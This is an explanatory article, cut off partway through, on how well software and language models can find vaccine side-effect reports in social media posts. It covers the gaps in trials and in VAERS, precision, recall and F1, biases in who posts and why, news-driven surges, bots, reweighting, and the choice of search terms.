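# How reliably AI can extract vaccine side effects from social media posts

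## Why vaccine safety monitors look at social media

Vaccine safety monitors watch for health problems after a vaccine has gone into general use. Around the world, they rely mainly on reports that patients, clinicians and manufacturers send to health agencies. Since about 2010, researchers have also tried using posts on Twitter (now X), Reddit, Facebook and patient forums in which people mention falling ill after a shot. There are too many posts for staff to read, so software picks out the ones that describe a health problem after a vaccination, translates each problem into a medical term and adds it to a count.

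Monitors are interested in posts because clinical trials and official reports both leave gaps.

### What trials miss

Vaccine trials seldom enrol more than some tens of thousands of people, which is too few to detect some rare risks. *Active Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. If it normally affects 1 person in 100,000, a trial would need more than 4.7 million participants to detect a doubling of the risk. The paper also points out that trials tend to leave out pregnant women and people with weak immune systems, and often end too early to catch late problems.

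A vaccine may cause a side effect even if no one in its trial had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If none of n people had the event, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). So a trial that gives a vaccine to 30,000 people and finds no cases cannot exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would mean a thousand cases among ten million vaccinated people.

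RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, is the standard example of a vaccine whose trials were too small to confirm a rare side effect. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and vomiting in young children. According to the National Academies, in 27 trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants given a placebo developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The rates were about 5 and 2 per 10,000, but with so few cases, chance could easily explain the difference (p > 0.45). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the vaccine in August 1998. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later estimated that it caused 1 or 2 extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

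### Official reports, and what they can establish

The first warning about RotaShield came from a spontaneous reporting system, an official database of reports that people send in. The American one for vaccines is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC and the FDA run together. Patients, relatives, clinicians and manufacturers can file a report without showing that the vaccine caused the problem, and the law requires clinicians and manufacturers to report certain events. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* lists what a report contains: the vaccine, the date of vaccination, the date the problem began, other illnesses and medicines, and some medical history. When a report describes a death, a hospital stay, a permanent disability or something similarly serious, staff try to get more information from the patient's clinicians.

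By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield vaccination. CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated, and the vaccine later left the market.

The episode shows the difference between three terms that people often confuse. An infant who develops intussusception a week after a dose has had an adverse event, which means only that a health problem followed a vaccination. Fifteen such reports in less than a year amounted to a safety signal, a reason to investigate. Researchers established intussusception as an adverse reaction to RotaShield, a harm that the vaccine causes, only after comparing vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. Even then, the vaccine had not necessarily caused every case in the database, because between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants develop intussusception from other causes before their first birthday. A social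 media post can at best document an adverse event.

VAERS has well-known faults, and most of them also matter when the source is a social media post. The most familiar is underreporting. Miller, McNeil and colleagues measured it in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) by dividing the rate of reports in VAERS by the rate of cases in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC project that links vaccination records to the health records of several large healthcare organisations. After the 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccine, one review of VAERS counted 86 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome over 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. The Datalink had 9 cases in about 1.5 million doses, or 6.08 per million. By those figures, VAERS captured roughly 22% of cases.

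Depending on the vaccine, the share of cases reported to VAERS ranged from 12% to 64% for Guillain-Barré syndrome and from 13% to 76% for anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction. Older studies found 68% for paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine and under 1% for rash after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. These are rough estimates. The 64% rests on a single case in the Datalink, and the matching VAERS count included illnesses that began up to 200 days after the shot, while the Datalink stopped at 42. Still, the general pattern fits the official VAERS data guide, which says people are more likely to report a serious, unexpected problem than a sore arm. The 76% figure comes from the H1N1 vaccine, and health agencies had campaigned for reports during that pandemic. The share of cases reported can therefore change with publicity, which makes it hard to compare counts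 from one year to the next.

Another complaint is that collecting and reviewing cases by hand is too slow. He, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance*, argue that it could not keep pace when tens of millions of people received COVID-19 vaccines within a short period.

CDC's *About VAERS and the Collected Data* warns users of the public database that reports may be "incomplete, inaccurate, coincidental, or unverifiable". The number of reports also rises when vaccine side effects are in the news. Since May 2025, the public files have included follow-up and duplicate reports about the same patient and dose, so counting rows can count the same person more than once.

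The last fault is the hardest to fix. To judge whether a vaccine raises the risk of an illness, an analyst needs the true number of cases after vaccination, the number of people vaccinated, and the normal rate of the illness. The public VAERS database contains none of these numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* (2025). COVID-19 vaccines were a partial exception because CDC received reliable dose counts.

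More reports would help with only some of this. In October 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed paying physicians to report suspected vaccine injuries to VAERS, and it is updating the system so that people can file from a phone. In *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the physician Jake Scott welcomed easier filing but objected to the payments. He argued that paying for reports gathers more claims about cause without verifying any of them. The same objection applies more strongly to social media, because a post usually comes with no medical record and no one to telephone.

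### Why vaccines are a special case

Vaccines go mainly to healthy people, often to every child born in a given year, and the public expects them to be very safe. Most medicines go to people who are already ill and may accept some risk in exchange for relief. A vaccination programme can end because of a risk that a cancer patient would barely consider when choosing a treatment.

When a mass campaign vaccinates millions of people within a few weeks, some of them will fall ill in the following weeks for unrelated reasons. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) calculated in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* that among 10 million vaccinated people, 7.71 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome within six weeks by coincidence. The timing can be especially misleading in infants, because American children receive many of their vaccines between two and six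 months of age, when high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death are most common.

Suppose a monitor receives eight reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after such a campaign, the number expected by coincidence. If the reporting system catches between 12% and 64% of cases, the range Miller and colleagues found, those eight reports could represent about 12 to 67 real cases, and the upper end would be alarming. The expected number is also uncertain. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, a study of 126.7 million people in eight countries, found that the normal rate of deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg) varied from 387 to more than 1,400 per 100,000 person-years, depending on the database. A monitor who uses the wrong baseline can see a false safety signal or miss a real one.

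### What posts might add

People who would never fill in an official form may still complain online. According to Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media*, some people have not heard of the reporting system, and others find its terminology difficult or see no point in reporting. Posts are also available as soon as people write them, which appeals to anyone worried about delay.

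The broadest review of whether this works in practice is *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024), which covers 60 studies. Each study compared adverse events from social media with those from another source, such as official reports or product labels. Most concerned medicines other than vaccines, and only two used VAERS for the comparison. In 24 studies, social media revealed new or unexpected events, and in nine it revealed them earlier. Three studies concluded that routine monitoring of posts would not give earlier warnings, and several found no serious events.

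Support for social media as a supplement to existing systems appeared in 47 studies, but this is a count of opinions, and Golder and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies behind them. Only 13 of the 60 tried to separate people's own experiences from other mentions, such as a shared news story or a general worry. The best-known negative verdict comes from WEB-RADR, a large project on Twitter and Facebook, which concluded that looking for safety signals there "performs poorly". Golder and colleagues reply that WEB-RADR found its adverse events mostly by matching strings of text, a crude method even then. Both sides may have a point, since poor results can come from the posts themselves or from the method used to extract information from them, and the final outcome alone does not show which is responsible.

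Posts seem to describe mild complaints more than any other kind. These are also the complaints VAERS misses most, but they are seldom safety officers' main concern.

### From a person to a signal

Between an illness and a safety signal lie eight links, and each passes on only part of what it receives.

1. A person has a health problem after a vaccination and notices it.
2. That person, or someone who knows them, writes a post about it in everyday language.
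3. Researchers collect posts, usually by searching for words such as "vaccine" or "flu shot". A post that uses none of their search words never enters the collection.
4. Human readers label a sample of the posts. Their judgements, the reference labels, serve to train a model and to score it.
5. The model reads the posts. In classification it decides whether a whole post contains an adverse event mention; in extraction it marks the exact words that name the event, the vaccine or the dose.
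6. Coding turns those words into a standard medical term, usually one from MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators use.
7. Software counts the coded mentions for each vaccine and event.
8. A safety officer compares the count with some expectation, for instance by asking whether people mention the event more often with one vaccine than with others, and decides whether it is a safety signal.

Guellil and colleagues illustrate the middle steps of this chain with a post about the psychiatric medicine quetiapine, in which the writer reports feeling "knackered when i wake". Classification should flag the post, extraction should mark those four words, and coding should produce the MedDRA term "Groggy on awakening".

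Software can read these posts in three ways. A dictionary method searches them for terms from a prepared list of symptoms and products. A fine-tuned language model is first trained on a large body of text to learn general patterns of language, then trained further on posts that people have labelled for this task. A prompted large language model is a general-purpose system, like those behind chatbots, that receives the task as written instructions, sometimes with a few examples, and needs no further training.

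### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score all three families in the same way, by comparing the output with the reference labels. Take an invented test of 1,000 posts, of which 100 contain a true adverse event mention:

| | True mention | No mention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the post | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| System passes over the post | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

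Precision is the share of flagged posts that are correct: 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of true mentions that the system finds: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system cannot score well by neglecting one of them. If it flagged every post, recall would be 1.0 and precision 0.10. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18. Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse guide, because a program that never flags anything would be right about 900 of these 1,000 posts while missing every post it should have flagged.

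F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a safety officer may care more about recall. A false alarm takes someone a minute to read, whereas a missed post might have been the first account of a rare and serious illness. F1 also doesn't show which 20 posts the system missed. If they were a random fifth, the counts would be too low but would still rise and fall with the true number. If they were the posts in slang, or the ones about a symptom nobody had thought to list, one kind of event could vanish from the counts while F1 stayed at 0.73. Precision also falls when true mentions are rarer than they were in the test.

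Even a model that makes no mistakes, with an F1 of 1.0 on any collection of posts, can produce a misleading count. If a television report covers heart problems after a vaccine, twice as many people might post about chest pain within days, including some who had the pain weeks earlier and had not thought it worth mentioning. The model would read every post correctly and the count would double, though the vaccine would be no more dangerous than before. A test score measures only how well the model reads posts. Whether the count can warn a safety officer of a real problem also depends on the other steps between a symptom and the count, such as whether people post about it, and each step needs its own check.

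## Who posts about side effects, and what prompts them

Most people who feel ill after a vaccination don't appear in a collection of social media posts. To appear, a person has to get the vaccine, notice a symptom, use a platform that researchers search, decide to write about the symptom, and post publicly. Some people are more likely than others to meet these conditions, and some symptoms are more likely to be posted about, so the collection is not a representative sample.

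In an invented example, a million people get a vaccine and 600,000 of them have a sore arm. One in 200 of those people posts about it, which makes 3,000 posts. Another 20 people have a serious event, and 1 in 5 of them posts, which makes 4 posts. There are 30,000 sore arms for every serious event among the vaccinated people, but only 750 among the posts. An analyst who treated the posts as a fair sample would overestimate how common the serious event is, compared with sore arms, by a factor of 40, which is the ratio of the two posting rates (1/5 ÷ 1/200).

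A filter that affects both groups equally reduces the number of posts but doesn't change the ratio. If half of these people write in a private group, 1,500 public posts about sore arms remain, and 2 about the serious event. The ratio is still 750 to 1, but chance now has a large effect on whether the serious event appears at all. If each of the 20 patients has a 1 in 10 chance of posting publicly, there is a 12% chance that none of them does.

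Official reports are selective too. Suppose 20 people have a serious event after vaccination and 600,000 have sore arms, a ratio of 30,000 sore arms to 1 serious event. If doctors and patients report half of the serious events but only 1 in 1,000 sore arms, the database holds 10 reports of the serious event and 600 of sore arms, a ratio of 60 to 1. Posts with a ratio between these two would look mild next to the database, even though they overrepresent the serious event. Most research on the subject compares posts with official reports because the true number of events is usually unknown. A finding that posts are "milder" therefore depends on both which events people post about and which they report.

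### Who uses which platform

People seldom give their age in a post, so surveys of platform use are the best guide to who could have written it. Between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,511 US adults which platforms they ever use.

| Share who ever use it (%) | Facebook | Instagram | TikTok | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 69 | 79 | 65 | 40 | 31 |
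| Aged 30–49 | 78 | 64 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Aged 50–64 | 71 | 41 | 31 | 18 | 17 |
| Aged 65 and over | 59 | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Men | 63 | 45 | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| Women | 77 | 56 | 43 | 23 | 14 |
| High school or less | 67 | 42 | 43 | 12 | 14 |
| College graduates | 70 | 59 | 28 | 36 | 22 |

Platform use varies most with age. Adults under 30 are more than six times as likely as those over 65 to use Reddit, yet older people are a main target group for several vaccines, including those against shingles, influenza and COVID-19. Facebook is the only one of these five platforms that most older people use. Graduates will be overrepresented in a study of Reddit and underrepresented in one of TikTok.

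"Ever use" also counts people who don't use a platform every day. About a fifth of American adults used X in 2025, but only 10% did so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025). A platform's users can also change quickly. In the same report, the share of Democrats using X fell from 26% in 2023 to 19% in 2025, while the share of Republicans rose from 20% to 24% (counting people who lean towards either party). Anyone comparing vaccine posts on X from those two years is comparing different groups of users, which matters if opinions about vaccines differ by party.

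Social media use varies about as much by country as by age. Across the European Union, 67% of people used social media in 2025, ranging from 56% in Italy to 90% in Denmark, according to data.europa.eu's *Social media use in the EU*. The Brussels Times' *EU youth drive soaring social network use amid stark generational divide*, drawing on official statistics, reported a share of 89% among Europeans aged 16 to 29. Most people who engage with political and social content on social media only read it, and 41% of those aged 55 and over do not engage with it at all, compared with 14% of those aged 15 to 24. People may behave differently with health complaints, but these figures suggest that older users are less likely to post than younger ones.

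About 2.2 billion people have no internet access, and 96% of them live in low- and middle-income countries, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency (*Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides*, 2025). In low-income countries, only 23% of people are online, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Rural people and women are also less likely to be online. Monitoring posts would therefore reveal very little about the side effects of a malaria vaccine given mainly to young children in rural Africa.

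The mix of countries in a collection of posts can differ greatly from what surveys would predict. Ried and Seifert (2026), in *Social media data and its potential for pharmacovigilance*, looked for posts about overgrown gums, a known adverse reaction to several medicines. Among the 231 posts whose country they could establish, 24% came from India and 0.9% from China, though the two countries have similar populations. This is partly because they searched in English and German, on platforms that few people in mainland China can reach. Ried and Seifert also mention censorship and differences in how willing people are to discuss their health in public.

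Of the 50,655 reports that VAERS received in 2025, 28.6% concerned someone under 18, according to *Factors associated with serious adverse event following immunization*. Infants, a main target of vaccination, cannot post on social media, so a parent has to write for them. Most parents of young children are in the age groups that use these platforms heavily, so infants may still appear in posts. However, a parent can see a fever or a rash but not a headache. Very old people may also depend on a relative to post for them, and that relative may live elsewhere and hear only about the worst side effects.

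### Which complaints people write about

The best-known measurement of these biases concerns medicines, not vaccines. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared patient reviews from AskaPatient.com, where people rate their medicines, with reports to the FDA. It covered atorvastatin, a common cholesterol medicine, and sibutramine, a weight-loss drug that left the US market in 2010 because of heart attacks and strokes. Reviewers of atorvastatin were 53.9 years old on average, against 64.0 in the FDA reports. For sibutramine, the averages were 36.8 and 43.8. The ratio of men to women was about the same in both sources.

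The gap in severity was far larger. Among atorvastatin reviews that mentioned pain, 2.5% described something serious by the FDA's definition, such as a hospital stay or lasting disability, compared with 38.2% of FDA reports of pain. For heart and circulation problems with sibutramine, the shares were 7.9% and 63.0%, though the first is based on only 3 of 38 reviews. The same complaints also recurred across reviews. Reviewers gave sibutramine, which regulators withdrew, an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for atorvastatin. People may tolerate a dry mouth when they are losing weight, but those taking atorvastatin notice sore muscles and can't feel their cholesterol falling.

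*Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* (Karapetiantz, Bellet and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar gap in France for six other medicines. Drug safety specialists read 5,149 forum posts and accepted 1,284 as plausible cases, which the team compared with 2,521 cases in the national database. After adjustment for the uneven number of posts per medicine, 4% of the forum cases were serious, against 46% of the official ones. The forum cases included 3 deaths and the database cases 61. Some of the difference may come from missing detail. Only 6% of the posts gave the outcome, and a reviewer cannot class a case as serious if the writer never mentions going to hospital.

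Other gaps probably reflect what patients can notice. Liver and gallbladder problems made up 137 of the 5,262 reactions in the French database, but only 3 of the 3,001 in the forums. For blood disorders, the counts were 86 and 0. Many of these conditions show up only in a blood test. *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance* describes the same pattern in forums on Parkinson's disease, where people wrote a lot about effects on their skin, which worried them, and nothing about effects on metabolism that a doctor would have to diagnose. This is a serious gap for vaccines, because patients can't feel a low platelet count, which is one of the signs of the rare clotting disorder linked to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine.

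There is less evidence on vaccines themselves, and it seems contradictory at first. *Monitoring Mentions of COVID-19 Vaccine Side Effects on Japanese and Indonesian Twitter* found that, for most side effects, the share of Twitter users who mentioned them was far below the officially published rate. Fever was overrepresented relative to milder complaints. The search terms may explain part of the shortfall, because ordinary people may not write "muscle pain". *Mild Adverse Events of Sputnik V Vaccine in Russia*, which analysed posts on the messaging service Telegram, also raises the possibility that people don't bother to mention less troublesome effects.

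Yet *Mapping global public perspectives on mRNA vaccines and therapeutics* found a focus on much more serious outcomes on Twitter. The most common entries in VAERS after mRNA COVID-19 vaccines included fatigue, fever, cough and headache. On Twitter, the most common terms from the same list were "death", "myocarditis" (inflammation of the heart muscle) and "infection".

These studies probably disagree because they counted different things. Duh and colleagues and the French team had people read each post and discard hearsay. The Twitter comparison counted how often terms appeared, so a post sharing an article about myocarditis counted as much as one from a patient who had it. First-hand accounts seem to be milder than official reports, while general talk about a vaccine is much more alarming. A system that cannot separate the two will mix opposite biases, and the mix will change with the week's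 news.

### Why a person bothers to write

Whether people post may depend more on being ill, and staying ill, than on being young. Dirkson, den Hollander and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Bias in Web-Based Patient-Generated Health Data of Dutch Patients*, surveyed people with a rare tumour of the digestive tract. Starting from a list of patients has an advantage over comparing posts with reports, because it includes patients who never go online. Of the 328 who answered, 46 used a patient forum for their disease and 273 did not.

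Forum users and non-users did not differ significantly in age, sex or social class. The median age was 65 among users and 68 among non-users. But 48% of users were receiving treatment for an incurable tumour, compared with 15% of non-users. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of using a forum were about ten times as high for these patients as for people who considered themselves cured. There were only 46 users, so this estimate is very rough (95% interval 1.5 to 69), and the survey could have missed a moderate difference between men and women. It also measured who used the forums, not who posted, and many users only read.

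Of the people who went there, 40% did so when they had a question about their illness and 31% when they noticed new symptoms. Among those who stayed away, 29% felt no need for contact with other patients and 13% found it too confronting. Only 8 of 265 cited a lack of skills, equipment or interest in using the internet for this purpose.

Vaccines don't fit this pattern well. People with cancer can join a community where others expect to hear about side effects, but someone with a day of fever after a flu shot has no such group and little reason to look for one. That changes if the fever turns into months of fatigue. Vaccine forums and groups therefore probably collect long, unresolved and unexplained illnesses, while general platforms probably collect whatever people think is worth a passing remark. Only 6 of the 328 Dutch patients used general platforms such as Facebook or Twitter to talk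 to fellow patients outside a dedicated group.

Researchers also cannot see much of this conversation. The largest forum for the Dutch patients' disease is a Facebook group, and about a third of American adults use WhatsApp, where messages are private. Ried and Seifert, like most researchers, did not collect posts restricted to friends or followers. If people prefer to describe embarrassing or frightening symptoms in private, that alone will make those symptoms rarer in public posts.

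### News, controversy and imitation

Because these filters change over time, a monitor can't simply ignore the absolute numbers and watch for changes. The number of posts can double because more people got vaccinated, because a larger share of them fell ill, or because a larger share decided to write.

The number of people getting vaccinated changes with the season. Reports to VAERS in 2025 held steady until August, then climbed to 7,492 in October, 78% above their early summer level. Americans get their influenza and COVID-19 shots in autumn, so a rise like this can happen without any new danger. Analysts can use dose counts to correct for this seasonal change, at least roughly.

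News is harder to correct for, and the clearest example is the AstraZeneca vaccine. On 7 March 2021, Reuters reported that Austria was suspending doses after a nurse developed clots and died. *How Vaccination Rumours Spread Online* traced the story on Facebook, where the first posts to cite it appeared the same day on pages in Uganda, India and the Philippines. Someone mapping those posts to look for side effects would have found a cluster thousands of kilometres from the patient. The paper reports 4,153 public posts about clotting, which drew about 300,000 likes, shares and comments. The number of posts closely tracked Google searches on the subject (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

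On Twitter, *Monitoring User Opinions and Side Effects on COVID-19 Vaccines in the Twittersphere* found the same sequence. Tweets about the vaccine and its side effects increased from December 2020 to February 2021 but rarely mentioned clots. Mentions of clots peaked in the first half of March, when Germany and other countries paused vaccination. Most of these tweets shared or discussed news and did not describe anyone's own illness. Patients with clots may still have posted before March, because the disorder is so rare that even if 1 in 5 had written about it, there would have been few posts. After the news broke, any such posts were mixed in with thousands of comments about it.

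First-hand accounts can be a small share of posts about a side effect. *The Use of Social Media* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a review of 14 studies, describes research on rosiglitazone, a diabetes medicine that regulators restricted over heart risks. Posts about the medicine and heart problems became more frequent as regulators acted, but of 2,537 such posts, only 10 described a personal experience.

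Discarding every shared article would not remove the influence of news, because news also prompts people to post genuine accounts, as in the earlier example of chest pain. It also leads people to file reports in official databases. In 2017 a new formula of Levothyrox, a thyroid medicine, became a national controversy in France. Karapetiantz, Audeh and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, found that forum posts about it rose sharply in August 2017, the same month patients sent many more reports to the regulator. The controversy could have driven both increases, so the two sources may not independently confirm each other.

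One person's account may also lead several others in the same discussion to describe the same reaction, as Karapetiantz and colleagues warn in the French forum comparison. Even if all those replies are honest, a monitor would overestimate how common that reaction is compared with reactions nobody brought up.

Reading about symptoms may even make people feel worse. Tan, Colagiuri and Barnes (2022), in *Factors Moderating the Link between Personal Recounts of COVID-19 Vaccine Side Effects*, surveyed 280 vaccinated adults in Australia. People who remembered seeing more severe accounts on social media reported more severe side effects of their own, after both the first and the second dose. The association was modest, and stronger among people who worried about side effects. Expectation may contribute, since people who expect a symptom are more likely to notice it. But the survey asked about both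 the posts and the side effects afterwards, so people who felt worse may have looked for accounts like their own or remembered them better. If expectation does contribute, frightening posts could increase the number of people who have symptoms as well as the number who write about them.

### Repeat posts, campaigns and bots

One person can write many posts. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Social Media Analysis for Pharmacovigilance of COVID-19 Vaccinations* collected four months of British posts about problems after vaccination. On Facebook, 14,346 users wrote 46,762 posts, an average of 3.26 each. On Twitter the average was about 2, excluding retweets. The standard deviation on Facebook was 6.4, so a small number of accounts wrote a disproportionate share of the posts. An analyst who treated each Facebook post as a separate patient would count more than three times as many patients as there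 were users, and the error would be largest for the topics the most prolific accounts posted about.

Counting each account once is an easy way to reduce duplicate reports, but it doesn't remove them all. Karapetiantz and colleagues point out that the same patient may write on several forums under different names, and that users quote each other's stories. Counting each account only once can also miss separate events. If someone writes about a fever on Monday and chest pain on Friday, the count could leave out the chest pain, which may be the more important report.

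Some accounts have no patient behind them. Lee and colleagues describe a study of 935,246 Facebook and Twitter posts about ten products, in which a quarter of the posts were spam. To exclude bots (accounts run by software), Ried and Seifert checked how much each account had posted, whether its posts looked generic, how many followers it had, whether its profile gave details such as a home town or employer, and whether the same post appeared on several platforms. They could do this by hand because they had only about 250 posts. A patient who opens an anonymous account to write about an embarrassing symptom could be mistaken for a bot under these criteria, because the account would have few followers and no listed employer.

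Organised campaigns are even harder to identify because real people take part in them. If a group asks its members to share their vaccine injuries on a certain day, some will describe real illnesses, some will repeat a friend's story, and the timing of the surge won't show when the illnesses occurred. *Low credibility URL sharing on Twitter during reporting linking rare blood clots* shows how difficult it is to prove that a campaign took place. At the height of the AstraZeneca coverage, a larger share of tweets about that vaccine linked to unreliable websites, and users passed those tweets on more often. Tweets in the comparison datasets showed no significant change. The data could not show whether those websites had deliberately pushed the links or ordinary users had shared whatever they came across. A burst of near-identical wording from new accounts would be better evidence of a campaign,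 though careful organisers can avoid creating that pattern.

### Moderation and access to data

Platform rules also affect which posts researchers can study. Twitter began removing certain false claims about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020 and stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022. Moderators and automatic filters can mistake a true account of an illness for a false claim, and people who fear a ban may post nothing or use vaguer words. A post that was removed in 2021 could have stayed up if it had been written in 2023. Researchers can't easily measure the effect because the deleted posts are missing from their data.

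Researchers may be unable to get even the posts that stay up. Twitter, which supplied the data for much of the research on COVID-19 vaccines, ended free access in 2023. Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) said they used Reddit for *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, a study of two diabetes and weight-loss medicines, partly because data from other large platforms was restricted, unreliable or too expensive. They could use 410,198 Reddit posts because other researchers had already compiled and published them.

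The choice of platform changes who appears in the research. Reddit reaches 40% of American adults under 30 but 6% of those over 65, and Sehgal and colleagues note that its users are more often male and disproportionately American. A monitoring programme that moved from Facebook to Reddit because of cost would lose most of its older users, and its counts from before and after the move would not be comparable.

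### Whether reweighting can repair the sample

Pollsters face a similar problem, and their standard remedy is to weight the answers. If women make up half of the population but 40% of respondents, the pollster gives each woman's answer a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each man's 50/60, or 0.83. The same method can correct some kinds of bias in posts.

About 4% of the Reddit users who reported side effects in the study by Sehgal and colleagues described reproductive symptoms, notably menstrual changes. Suppose that 40% of the users who reported side effects were women, and that only women described reproductive symptoms. The rate among women would be 10%. If women make up half of the people who report side effects from these medicines, the corrected overall rate would be 5%. This correction improves the estimate only if women who post on Reddit resemble other women with side effects in how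 often they have menstrual symptoms and mention them.

The condition fails when posting depends on the symptom itself. In the example at the start of this section, suppose everyone who posted was under 40 and the analyst weights each post to correct for this. The 3,000 posts about sore arms and the 4 about the serious event get the same weight, so the ratio stays at 750 to 1. Weighting by age, sex or country cannot restore the true ratio of 30,000 to 1, because the distortion arises within each group. The analyst would need to know what share of people with each symptom posted about it, which surveys of platform use do not measure.

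Among the Dutch tumour patients, forum users matched other patients fairly well in age, sex and social class, so weighting for these characteristics would have changed little. The large difference was in the stage of treatment, which a standard demographic correction ignores. Dirkson and colleagues leave statistical correction to future work and question how far it is possible when a forum does not record the relevant characteristics.

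Posts often leave out even basic details about the patient. In the French comparison, only 4.8% of the forum cases (61 of 1,284) gave the patient's age as a number, and fewer than half gave the patient's sex. Software can guess a writer's age from a profile or writing style, but any errors carry over into weights based on that guess, and the writer may be a parent describing a child.

Weighting posts to match the vaccinated population can also magnify errors in groups that post little. If people over 65 are 20% of those vaccinated but 2% of those who post, each of their posts counts ten times, so one joke that the software misreads as a side effect becomes ten cases. Weighting can't correct for groups that don't post at all, such as people without internet access.

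Reweighting also assumes that posting habits stay stable long enough to be measured. In March 2021 they changed within days. That was too fast for weights based on a yearly survey to reflect, and the change had little to do with the characteristics such surveys record.

A better fix would start from a list of vaccinated people, as the Dutch study started from a list of patients, and ask them which symptoms they had and whether they posted about any of them. This would directly measure how often people post about common symptoms. But for an event that affects 20 people in a million, a survey of 50,000 would find only one case on average, so the posting rate for rare events, which matters most to a safety officer, would remain a guess.

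### Official reports come from volunteers too

Official reports also depend on who chooses to send them in, so none of this necessarily makes posts a worse source. Two thirds of the COVID-19 vaccine reports in VAERS and 72% of those in Germany were from or about women, according to *National Pharmacovigilance Assessment of Oral Adverse Events Following COVID-19 Vaccination in Germany*. People aged 18 to 59 accounted for 83% of the German reports and 57% of the American ones. Some of this reflects who got vaccinated, and women may have more side effects, but two official systems covering largely the same vaccines still had very different samples.

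Public attention also affects how many reports official systems receive. *Oral Adverse Events Following COVID-19 Vaccination* calculated that in 2021 VAERS received 136.3 reports per 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine and 4.0 per 100,000 doses of seasonal influenza vaccine. COVID-19 vaccines do cause more fevers and sore arms, but not 34 times as many. Over roughly the same period, Saudi Arabia recorded 42 adverse events per 100,000 doses, about a third of the American rate, according to *Pattern of self-reported adverse events related to COVID-19 vaccines in Saudi Arabia*. VAERS also contains many duplicates. *Usefulness of Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System for Machine-Learning Based Vaccine Research* started with 892,213 reports on COVID-19 vaccines and had 643,522 left after merging repeated reports and cleaning up the text.

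Supporters of social media monitoring can also argue that it picks up side effects from people who never report them, and the French data partly support this. Only 4.8% of the cases in the national database came from people outside the health professions, so the forums offered a point of view that the database mostly lacked. Unexpected reactions, meaning those not listed in the product information, appeared in 24% of forum cases and 17% of official ones. The forums also contained 193 unexpected reactions that were absent from the database for these medicines, but Karapetiantz and colleagues classed only seven of them as serious, including crying, fatigue and irritability.

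That suggests posts and official reports describe different complaints, but it is weaker evidence that they come from different people. To show that posts come from people missing from official reports, researchers would have to ask posters whether they or their doctor had also filed a report. Combining the two sources would count many patients twice if most had, but if few had, it would add patients whom the official system misses, though mostly those with milder problems.

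An analyst can see bias more easily in the French database than in social media posts. The database gave the patient's age in 93% of cases and the sex in more than 99%. With those details and a count of doses for each age group, an analyst can see that there are few reports from very old people and judge whether the number is low for the doses they received. Most posts don't show the patient's age, so the analyst cannot tell which age groups are missing.

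## Finding rare side-effect posts among millions

Few public posts about vaccines describe anyone's side effects. In an Australian study of English-language tweets from 2018 and 2019, the share was about 1 in 70. Researchers therefore narrow a collection in stages by searching for certain words, filtering out posts on other subjects, and running a classifier on what remains. Every stage can lose real side-effect mentions along with the irrelevant posts, and these losses are hard to count because people seldom read what they discard.

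### Choosing the search words

Searching only for "vaccine" misses posts that say "flu shot", "jab" or "vax", and posts that misspell the word. Adding more terms brings in more irrelevant posts. Khademi Habibabadi (2020), in *Vaccine safety surveillance using social media data*, a doctoral thesis from Monash University, gives the example of "MMR", which stands for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine but is constantly used by online gamers to mean "matchmaking rating". Khademi Habibabadi also rejected "shot" and "jab" as search terms on their own because they have too many other meanings. Even the plainest terms can be ambiguous, and 282 of the tweets that survived filtering were about a rock band called The Vaccines.

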